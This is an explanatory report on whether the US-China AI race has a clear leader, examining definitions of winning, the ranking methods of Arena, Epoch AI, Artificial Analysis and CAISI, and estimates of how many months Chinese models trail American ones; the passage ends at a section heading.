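# Whether the AI Race Has a Clear Leader, and Whether AI Is Still in Its Infancy

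## What people mean by leading the AI race

The "AI race" is the competition, among companies and between the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Politicians, investors and analysts often disagree about who is ahead. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how good the latest Chinese systems are, but much of it is about what would count as winning. Some observers think AI is still too early in its development for the question to have an answer.

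### The competitors and the basic terms

A model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, computer code, images or actions. What it has learned is stored as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and a lab is a company or institute that trains models at or near that level.

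The historian Niall Ferguson, in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as the American companies at the head of the field. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan picks out DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, on the Chinese side. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports in *Two Loops* (2026) that both countries now have several organisations near the edge of what AI can do. Ferguson describes two races, one among the American companies and one between the two states. The United States could therefore lead China even if no single American company led the others.

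The US and Chinese governments compete differently from the labs. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and leaves most of the spending to private firms. Beijing steers its AI industry through state plans and presses factories, schools and hospitals to adopt the technology. Everyone else is far behind, at least in frontier models. The Harvard economist Jason Furman told Jacob Sweet in *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026) that Europe has one that is "OK" but is not a contender, and that no other region has one. Other economies still matter as suppliers. South Korea, for instance, makes high-end semiconductors.

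A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, along with the chips that supply it. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download it, run it on their own computer and alter it. Customers of a closed model send requests to the company's computers, and the company controls what they get back and how long they have access. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, compared a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. He added that many "open" models are only partly open, since their makers may keep the training data secret.

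Most of the best American models are closed and most of the leading Chinese ones are open, which makes it harder to say which country leads. A country can trail on benchmarks and still supply the models that much of the world builds on.

### Where the race language comes from

In 2017, China's State Council, or cabinet, published a long-term plan that called for the country's AI industry to reach a "world-leading level" of competitiveness by 2030, as Joe Wilkins recounts in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*.

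The idea of an AI race took hold in Washington under President Biden, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to three beliefs that became popular among officials: that AI that could match humans was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would hold lasting dominance. The Trump administration made the language official. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes that one of Trump's first acts on returning to office was an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and that in May 2025 his AI adviser David Sacks cited the need to win the race as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. That July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, objects in Foreign Affairs'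 *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

Sacks's argument shows how flexible the word is, since other officials had cited the same race as a reason to keep chips from foreign buyers. Edelman thinks the US and Chinese governments both use the idea as a tool. He said it is often used in the United States to justify policies after the fact, while in China it is more deeply built into politics and economic planning.

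### Rival ideas of winning

The most dramatic way to win the AI race would be to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. Being first would settle the race only if AGI gave the leader an advantage it could use to pull further ahead before rivals could copy it. If AGI arrives suddenly and then speeds up its own improvement, a lead of weeks might be enough.

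Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the first step of this reasoning. It argues that AI develops continuously along many dimensions, that no threshold confers unlimited power, and that competitors can and will replicate whatever one side achieves. It cites the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted four years. That example is weaker than it looks, because an AI model might help design its successor and an atomic bomb does not. But the objection to a threshold is a good one. Edelman remarked that nobody will get a memo on the day AGI arrives, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. If a form of AGI does exist, either reaching it first has not brought dominance or the definition is too loose to mark a finish line.

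Others want the lead because of what it would let them do. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build an advantage over China and then use the extra time to put safety first.

A more modest idea of winning is to have the best models at any given moment, without assuming that the contest ever ends. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington policy group, came close to this view at a congressional hearing. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports him saying that the side with the best models on the best infrastructure would probably win the race, and the century with it. He called compute the most important input. Chan, testifying to a House committee in April 2026, doubted that everything comes down to compute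 and AGI, but agreed that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if it did.

Chan's reason is that Chinese firms and officials mostly pursue other goals: cheap and efficient models, wide adoption, and AI inside physical products such as cars, phones and robots. A state programme called "AI Plus" promotes the technology in science, manufacturing, education and health care. These efforts would succeed if AI spread through the economy, whoever invented it. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University is known for a theory that countries rise more by spreading general technologies than by inventing them. He told Fox Business' *America's artificial intelligence advantage faces growing challenge from China's accelerated tech push* that the contest is a long-distance one to spread AI "throughout the entire economy". James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis would also look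 abroad, and says in NTD's *The Hidden Front in the US–China AI Race* that the thing to measure is global market share.

A country can achieve one of these aims without achieving another, so *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (Kahl and Mitre) counts at least five races between the two countries. These include races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. Some writers would drop the metaphor. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the competition with China is neither a race nor worth running. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the word "race" unsatisfactory because it implies a finish line, a winner and a loser.

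### Furman's case against a finish line

Furman made the fullest economic argument of this kind in the September 2026 interview. He said that no one can win because the race is constant and has no finish line. The remaining question is who needs to be at the front.

He compares AI to a car that keeps getting faster. If the labs raise its top speed from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then to 500, racing drivers will care, but for nearly everyone else even the difference between 100 and 500 is irrelevant. If AI is like that, the labs are competing for a shrinking group of customers who need the best models, while everyone else gets by with much weaker ones.

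The second part of the argument concerns market power. The labs' valuations and capital spending are what one would expect of companies about to dominate a whole market, as Google did in search and Meta in social networking. Those earlier firms benefited from network effects, which make a service more useful to each person as more people join. If a friend was on Facebook, Furman had to be there too. A friend's use of ChatGPT gives him no such reason to leave Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and switching between the two has so far been fairly easy. He thinks it is far from certain that "winner-take-most" will apply to AI companies. He also expects China and the United States to learn from and copy each other's advances.

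Furman makes an exception for security. He says that having the very best model matters a great deal in cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second best "just may not work". He also grants that where the frontier is located affects stock market values, and therefore who gets rich from owning the companies.

Anecdotes from companies that use AI offer some support for Furman's argument. Edelman says companies tell him privately that they are uncomfortable running Chinese open models but will do so anyway, because the models cost about 5 percent as much as American ones and are capable enough for the work. Chan cites a public example from Airbnb, whose chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that its customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen.

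One weakness of the car comparison is that it assumes the journey stays fixed. Drivers have no use for 500 miles an hour because roads and distances don't change. But a business that uses a model to answer customers' letters today may want one to run the whole department once a model can do it, and would then need the more capable model. A fast car also doesn't help engineers build a faster one, as an AI model might. Furman posed the comparison as a question about what the labs are building, and the answer depends on how much valuable work second-best models still can't do. His exception for security could also undermine his general conclusion, because anyone who thinks military and cyber power outweigh commerce can accept all of his reasoning and still conclude that the frontier matters most.

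### Opposed verdicts on the same contest

American officials express little doubt that their country is ahead. The Brookings discussion opened with recordings of President Trump saying the United States was leading China "by a lot" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying China trailed substantially. In October 2026 Petr Svab asked ten defence and cybersecurity experts about the race for The Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely opposed to the Chinese government. Its Chinese edition ran the survey as *美中AI競賽誰能勝出 聽聽10位專家意見* (2026), roughly "Who can win the US-China AI race? Ten experts' views". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, called the United States "a pretty clear winner", ahead "by every conceivable metric".

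Thayer's second phrase is too strong, and other people in the same survey gave counterexamples. Noah Kenney, who runs the consultancy Digital 520, said that the United States has better chip design, more data centres and most of the notable models, but that China is far ahead in the supply chain for components, without which American hardware could not go into mass production. David Ackerman of the Stimson Center pointed to manufacturing, saying that great technology is of limited use to a country that cannot roll it out. Electricity for large Chinese data centres also costs about half as much as for American ones, according to Scott Ebeling of BOX Energy Solutions. Even so, most of the ten agreed that the United States leads in frontier models, amount of compute and chip quality, and thought an outright Chinese victory unlikely. They disagree mostly about how much weight to give China's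 advantages.

The press now usually describes the lead as split between the United States and China. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, give American models the advantage but find China ahead in other areas. Caixin Global's *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025), a Chinese commentary, similarly puts the United States ahead in core technology and China ahead in how fast it builds infrastructure and in mass use.

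Commentators dispute both halves of that division. In Rzeczpospolita's *Chiny znalazły sposób na przewagę USA. Nowa rozgrywka o AI*, Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says that China already dominates open models and could dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Wilkins goes further and says China is "clearly taking the lead", based largely on research publications, patents and industrial robots. By contrast, a Foreign Affairs essay summarised in Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ* argues that the United States leads even in adoption.

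The Global Times, a newspaper under China's Communist Party, rejected the question in a September 2026 editorial responding to a research firm that had found Chinese investment and revenue below American levels. It argued that AI depends on a long industrial chain, from data, chips and models to factories and consumer devices, and that no single country can dominate every link. It acknowledged that the United States is strong in frontier models and high-end computing. The claim about the chain is almost certainly true, but a country can lead without dominating every link. The argument also suits a government whose firms trail in investment and revenue, much as the phrase "clear winner" suits a think tank allied with the administration in office.

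### A test for a clear leader

Thayer and the Global Times use different standards for leadership, which is one reason they can disagree about similar facts. A workable standard between theirs is that a clear leader is ahead on most of the measures that matter, by more than the measurement error, for long enough to benefit from the lead.

"Most" means that a leader need not be ahead on every measure, but that being ahead on just one, such as market value or patents, is not enough. It leaves open which measures matter, and the answer depends on what winning means. People who care about AGI will put compute and frontier models first, while those who care about diffusion will put adoption first. A verdict that holds under both rankings is stronger than one that depends on a particular ranking.

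The condition about error is needed because measurements of AI are rough. A model that answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly could easily, by luck alone, score anywhere from 72 to 88 on another 100 questions of the same kind. Estimates of time lags are even rougher. When asked how far ahead the American labs were, Edelman said that it depended on whom one asked: "Three months, six months, 18 months."

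How long a lead must last to be useful depends on what it is for. An intelligence agency that can break into a rival's networks may benefit from a lead of a few weeks. A company that wants to keep its customers needs a much longer lead if they can switch chatbots in an afternoon. A country that hopes to raise its productivity needs years, because firms take that long to reorganise their work around a new technology.

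## How models are scored and ranked

Most claims about which AI model is best rest on one of three methods. Users vote between pairs of answers, statisticians estimate each model's ability from its results on many tests, or an analyst averages test scores using weights the analyst chose. The methods broadly agree about large differences between models, but the dispute over who leads is mostly about small differences, where the methods are much less reliable.

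### Votes and Elo scores

Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site. The visitor may continue the conversation and then votes for the first answer or the second, calls it a tie, or rejects both as bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so voters can't simply favour a famous company. The site's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), announced the release of a dataset of 100,000 votes, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the total collected by 2024 at over a million.

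Arena turns the votes into Elo scores, a type of rating borrowed from chess. If one model's score is *d* points higher than another's, the probability that a voter prefers its answer is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Gap in points | Share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 39 | 55.6% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 300 | 85% |
| 400 | 91% |

Arena calculates the scores from the votes, using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to find the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Two AI models can be compared even if they were never matched directly, because their results against shared opponents provide indirect evidence. To estimate the error in the scores, Arena draws many random samples from its votes, recalculates the scores for each sample and measures how much they vary.

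The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change the predictions. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and a model with 1,500 points is not twice as good as one with 750.

### Stanford's 2.7 percent

The most quoted measure of the American lead over China comes from Arena scores. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), states that the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed". In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The American model's lead was 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's score.

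Dividing the 39-point gap by 400 gives 0.0975, and the formula then gives a 55.6 percent probability that a voter would prefer the American model to the Chinese one, leaving ties aside. That is about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons.

The 2.7 percent figure means very little because it depends on where the scale starts. The same lead would be 1.6 percent if Arena added 1,000 points to every score, and 8.4 percent if it subtracted 1,000. The percentage also depends on which score one divides by. The same chapter of the Stanford report gives a 49-point gap between closed and open models as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another, which match dividing by the higher score and by the lower score, respectively.

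Stanford HAI adds that the gap between the countries has stayed "in the single digits" over the past year. On this scale, a gap of 130 points would be under 10 percent, yet voters would prefer the leader more than two times in three. Some press coverage was more misleading. The Next Web (2026) set the 2.7 percent beside gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in 2023, as if the gap had shrunk from those figures to 2.7 percent. The 2023 figures are differences in test results, so they aren't comparable with a fraction of an Elo score.

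Still, the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed a great deal. In May 2023, the best American model scored more than 1,300 and the best Chinese one under 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). With a 300-point gap, voters prefer the leader about 85 percent of the time. By February 2025 the gap was 5 points, which means voters chose each model about equally often. It has since widened to 39.

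"Effectively closed" is therefore a little too strong. A few hundred direct votes are enough to distinguish a 55.6 percent preference from an even split, and Arena collects thousands, so the American lead in March was probably real, though small. That lead was only in how well the models pleased the website's visitors. Stanford HAI warns that voters' preferences may not match correctness and that answer length, style and order can sway them. The scores it used include a correction for style, but no correction helps when both models answer an easy request well. Votes on such requests could hide a larger gap on difficult work.

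### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Scores on benchmarks with right and wrong answers don't depend on popularity, but they are hard to combine because developers report results on different tests and each test is useful only for a while. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that models tend to max out a benchmark within one to three years.

Item response theory (IRT) gets around both problems. Psychologists developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. It estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, so 60 percent on a hard exam can indicate more ability than 80 percent on an easy one.

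The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses the simplest version. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and two more units raise it to 88 percent. This is called the one-parameter form because it distinguishes tasks only by their difficulty.

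CAISI then sets the scale so that a 200-point increase triples the odds of success. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model rated 200 points higher has a 75 percent chance. The mathematics is almost the same as Elo's, with a task in place of the opposing model. But a 39-point lead on Arena is not the same size as a 39-point lead at CAISI, because Arena's scores reflect the odds of pleasing a voter rather than of solving a task.

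The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, works with whole tests instead of single tasks. It therefore needs another number for each test, called the slope. Epoch AI models the expected score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one can soon do most of them. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

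Epoch gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks that are equally difficult, at 145.4 on the ECI scale. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. A 20-point lead on WeirdML and a 47-point lead on ARC-AGI can therefore reflect the same difference in ability, so headlines that compare percentage gaps across tests can be misleading.

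The ECI's zero and the size of its points are also arbitrary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, shows that shifting all the abilities and difficulties together, or stretching them while flattening the slopes, fits the data equally well. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and tells readers that absolute ECI values are "meaningless by themselves". Saying that one model's ECI is 3 percent higher than another's would have the same flaw as Stanford's figure.

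The more serious objection is that no single number can describe a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues concede this and chose one number for simplicity. They found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Labs seem to specialise in ways that an overall score doesn't show.

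The number does reflect something about capability, though. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62 percent for a typical single benchmark. *Messier* (2026) applied the one-parameter form to a separate collection of test results and ranked 74 models in an order similar to Epoch's. The broad ranking is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Epoch's data or formula.

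### Weighted averages

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes a popular ranking, uses a simpler method. It multiplies each test score by a weight and adds up the results. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25 percent of the total, and individual tests count for 5 to 15 percent.

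The equal split is as much a choice as any other weighting. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, reports that Mistral Large 4, from the French lab Mistral, scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category, an average of 26 (Raschka, 2026). If knowledge work counted for half and the other categories shared the rest equally, the model would score 31. If science counted for half, it would score 22. An office could justify the first weighting, and a physics laboratory the second.

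The choice of tests affects a ranking as much as the weights do. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Within days it replaced two tests that together made up 15 percent of the index, and then reported a tie at 53 points. Neither model had changed, but Astra did better than Fable on both new tests.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 points in August 2026 and 51 in September because the tests had become harder. Anyone who charts a company's progress across versions will therefore mistake changes in the tests for changes in its models. Artificial Analysis has good reasons for these revisions, since old tests stop separating the best models and private tests are harder to cheat on.

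Scores calculated with IRT still depend on this kind of judgement. CAISI gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and a government more worried about biology or persuasion would choose differently. Epoch's statistical model estimates how informative each benchmark is, but people still choose the benchmarks.

### Tuning, leaks and selective reporting

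Arena used to let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. Scores depend partly on luck, so the best of ten attempts will usually overstate the model's ability. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, more than twice the gap between the United States and China in March 2026. The researchers also submitted multiple versions to the real Arena and found that the best score could rise even when the versions were identical.

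A developer can do something similar with ordinary benchmarks by reporting only the flattering ones. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about equal to the leading American models. CAISI found V4 Pro well behind on several other tests. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 percent against 78 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI is an American agency assessing a Chinese competitor, and it built PortBench itself, so some suspicion is fair. However, CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, which DeepSeek had no obligation to do.

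A separate problem is contamination, in which a test's questions and answers end up in the training data, so a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Meta faced accusations of both tuning and contamination over its Llama 4 model in 2025, and disputed them. Test makers usually guard against contamination by keeping questions private. By September 2026, tests with private questions or answers made up 45 percent of Artificial Analysis's index, up from about 20 percent before that month's revisions.

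### Bad questions and ceilings

Some benchmark questions are wrong or ambiguous. Stanford (2025) reports that these flaws can promote weaker models and penalise better ones, for instance when a correct answer does not match a mistaken answer key.

Stanford HAI writes that invalid questions make up as much as 42 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but that figure may be too high. The accompanying chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally refers to the 50 items that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. If it does here, about 21 of those 50 questions were invalid, and the rate for the whole test is probably far lower.

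Scores near the maximum also make other comparisons harder to interpret. Early in 2026, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, all scored between 87 and 91.2 percent. Stanford HAI takes this as a sign that the leading models are converging, but it could equally mean that the test has become too easy. The top model made about a third fewer errors than the one in fifteenth place, a bigger difference than the 4-point spread suggests. Similarly, all four models in CAISI's comparison scored 90 percent or more on each of its three mathematics tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three but was still about 200 points behind it overall.

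### Effort and cost

Most leading models can reason for a longer or shorter time before they answer, so one model can have several scores. On a Berkeley test of how well models use software tools, a fast version of xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 69.6 percent with reasoning on and 58.3 percent with it off. Smaller details also affect scores. The Decoder, reporting on Epoch AI's research, describes a model that scored from 74 to 80 percent depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, scores moved by up to 11 points with changes to the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and guides it through a task.

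Testers also differ in how much work they allow a model to do. CAISI limits how much text a model can process in its software and cybersecurity tests. Artificial Analysis generally lets reasoning models write as much as their developers permit. A tight limit favours models that need little text to reach an answer over those that improve when allowed more.

Letting a model work longer costs more money, and most rankings leave out that cost. When Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53 points, Fable cost $7.63 per task and Astra $3.26. A customer with $4 to spend on each task would probably have ranked Astra first. Counting cost can also favour Chinese models. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at 42 points for less than a fifth of the cost.

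### Overlapping error bars

Rankings put models in order even when their scores are too close to show which is better. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 an ECI of 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, but the 90 percent intervals ran from 159.3 to 165.8 and from 159.0 to 164.9. Fable ranked first, but the evidence that it was the better model was very weak. The same caution applies to many adjacent models on Arena, where the top 15 were within about 46 points of one another early in 2026.

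To compare two models, it is better to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their scores than to check whether their separate intervals overlap. The common rule that overlapping intervals mean a tie is too strict. Suppose two models are 30 points apart and each score has a margin of error of 20 points. The intervals overlap, but independent errors partly cancel, so the margin of error on the difference is about 28 points and the 30-point lead is just statistically significant.

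Many benchmarks come with no such calculation. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, warns that without statistical tests many apparent wins could be chance. It also found that roughly half of benchmarks are meant to measure abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear, agreed definition. Error bars don't correct for unclear definitions or selective reporting. Arena's intervals show how much a score might change with a different sample of votes, and they would be just as narrow if a company had submitted the luckiest of ten versions.

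## How many months Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from a little over one month to about eight, and every overall estimate puts the United States ahead. The estimates vary partly because researchers use different tests and partly because they convert a gap in scores into a gap in time in different ways. The choice of conversion method can double the estimated lead even when the scores are the same.

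### Backward and forward lag

The backward lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that "the gap" usually means the backward lag, because it can be calculated from past releases. The forward lag can only be forecast until the follower catches up.

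If both sides improve steadily, one gap in scores gives both lags:

backward lag = gap in points / leader's points per year

forward lag = gap in points / follower's points per year

If the leader is 8 points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and gains 14 points a year, it passed the follower's current level about 7 months ago. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need almost 10 months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader will have improved further by then. The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed.

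Progress comes in jumps because labs release models every few weeks or months, so many analysts measure the gap by looking for a matching model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between an open model's release and the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least as high. By that measure, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, when it equalled GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index.

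Scores rarely match exactly, so an analyst has to compare the Chinese model with either the American model just above it, which understates the lag, or the one just below, which overstates it. scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines, which avoid that choice but can hide a real change of pace, such as a Chinese breakthrough, until several more models confirm it.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much this matters. It came out on April 24, 2026, and has an ECI of 149.2 in the scores that Epoch AI used that September. Five reasonable rules give five different backward lags:

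| Where the clock starts | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Last American record below V4 Pro (o3-pro, 147.5) | June 10, 2025 | 10.4 months |
| Trend line through American records reaches 149.2 | Mid-July 2025 | 9.3 months |
| First American model above V4 Pro (GPT-5, 150.0) | August 7, 2025 | 8.5 months |
| First American model more than 1 point above (GPT-5 Pro, 150.3) | October 7, 2025 | 6.5 months |
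| First American model above by clearly more than the error (Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1) | November 18, 2025 | 5.2 months |

The score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for V4 Pro runs from 147.5 to 151.2. At 14 points a year, an estimate such as 8.5 months could be off by about a month and a half in either direction for this reason alone.

### Why eight points came out as four months

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones for every day from January 1 to May 28. The open models trailed by an average of 8 points on the ECI, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11, and by an average of four months. These two results seem to conflict, because the ECI record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

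Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. Like Arena, it recalculates every model's score on many random samples of its data. An open model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples, so a model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

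The remaining month probably comes from the jumps between releases. A matching rule measures the lag from the day a better closed model comes out. A trend line treats the leader as improving between releases, so it tends to measure the lag from an earlier date, as it does for V4 Pro.

Six months is a better summary of Epoch AI's data than four. The 5 percent rule only identifies the most recent closed model that the open one might plausibly equal, and it allows for error in only one direction. Requiring strong evidence that the open model was better would have pushed the lag above six months.

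The lag in months also depends on how fast the record is rising. Before reasoning models, it rose by only about 6 points a year, so the same gap in ability meant a much longer lag. In mid-May 2024 the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2, was 4.2 points below GPT-4o, and an American model had passed DeepSeek-V2's level 14 months earlier. When the Chinese lab Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was 5.2 points below the best American model, but an American model had passed its level only 4.4 months earlier. The lag fell by two thirds, while the measured gap in points grew slightly. The 2024 scores have wide margins of error, so that growth may not be real, but the gap clearly did not shrink by anything like two thirds. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi similarly says that the lag is shorter than it was but "the months are denser now".

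### The record since 2023

Epoch AI directly compared the two countries' models from 2023 to the end of 2025. Every model that set an ECI record in that period was American. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and found the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating models within 1 point of each other as equal. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model matched it in May 2024.

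Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were only three months behind closed ones, with a gap of about 7 points. The two estimates differ even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open. One reason is that some of the best open models in earlier years were American, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The matching rule probably matters too, since a 7-point gap is hard to reconcile with a three-month lag at any rate at which the record score has risen.

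Epoch AI's September scores also make it possible to measure the forward lag after the fact, by finding the first Chinese model to equal or beat each American record:

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months |
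| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 months |

These times have not declined steadily. DeepSeek-R1, which shook stock markets in January 2025, came after the shortest wait in the table, and the next three waits were much longer. The recent figures also understate China's lag, because the table leaves out records that no Chinese model had yet matched. Six months after GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March 2026, it was still ahead of every Chinese model with an ECI score.

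Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, see a clearer trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview, open models took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They conclude that this lag halves with each era. But a fall from 8.5 months to 6 is much less than a halving, and they chose a new set of benchmarks for each era, partly by personal taste. The paper offers decent evidence that open models are catching up faster, but three eras are too few to establish a law.

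### What CAISI found

The most quoted official estimates come from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated the ability of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, then drew a straight trend line through the leading models of each country.

V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 12. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

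The tests that DeepSeek chose suggested that V4 Pro trailed by only two months, since its results were comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap depends heavily on the subject. V4 Pro was within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests and 5 points behind on a test of scientific reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose questions are mostly secret, it scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. The eight-month figure is an average across subjects, including some in which V4 Pro had nearly caught up and others in which it was far behind.

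CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) implies a shorter lag. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had ranked its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both at most two months old. The public tests partly supported this ranking. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and on two of three mathematics tests. But on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, it scored 42 percent, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8 and 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

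China's apparent two-month gain on the United States between April and June may come partly from a change of tests. GLM-5.2 did no better on PortBench than V4 Pro had, and CAISI's list of results for GLM-5.2 includes no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

### Objections to CAISI's estimates

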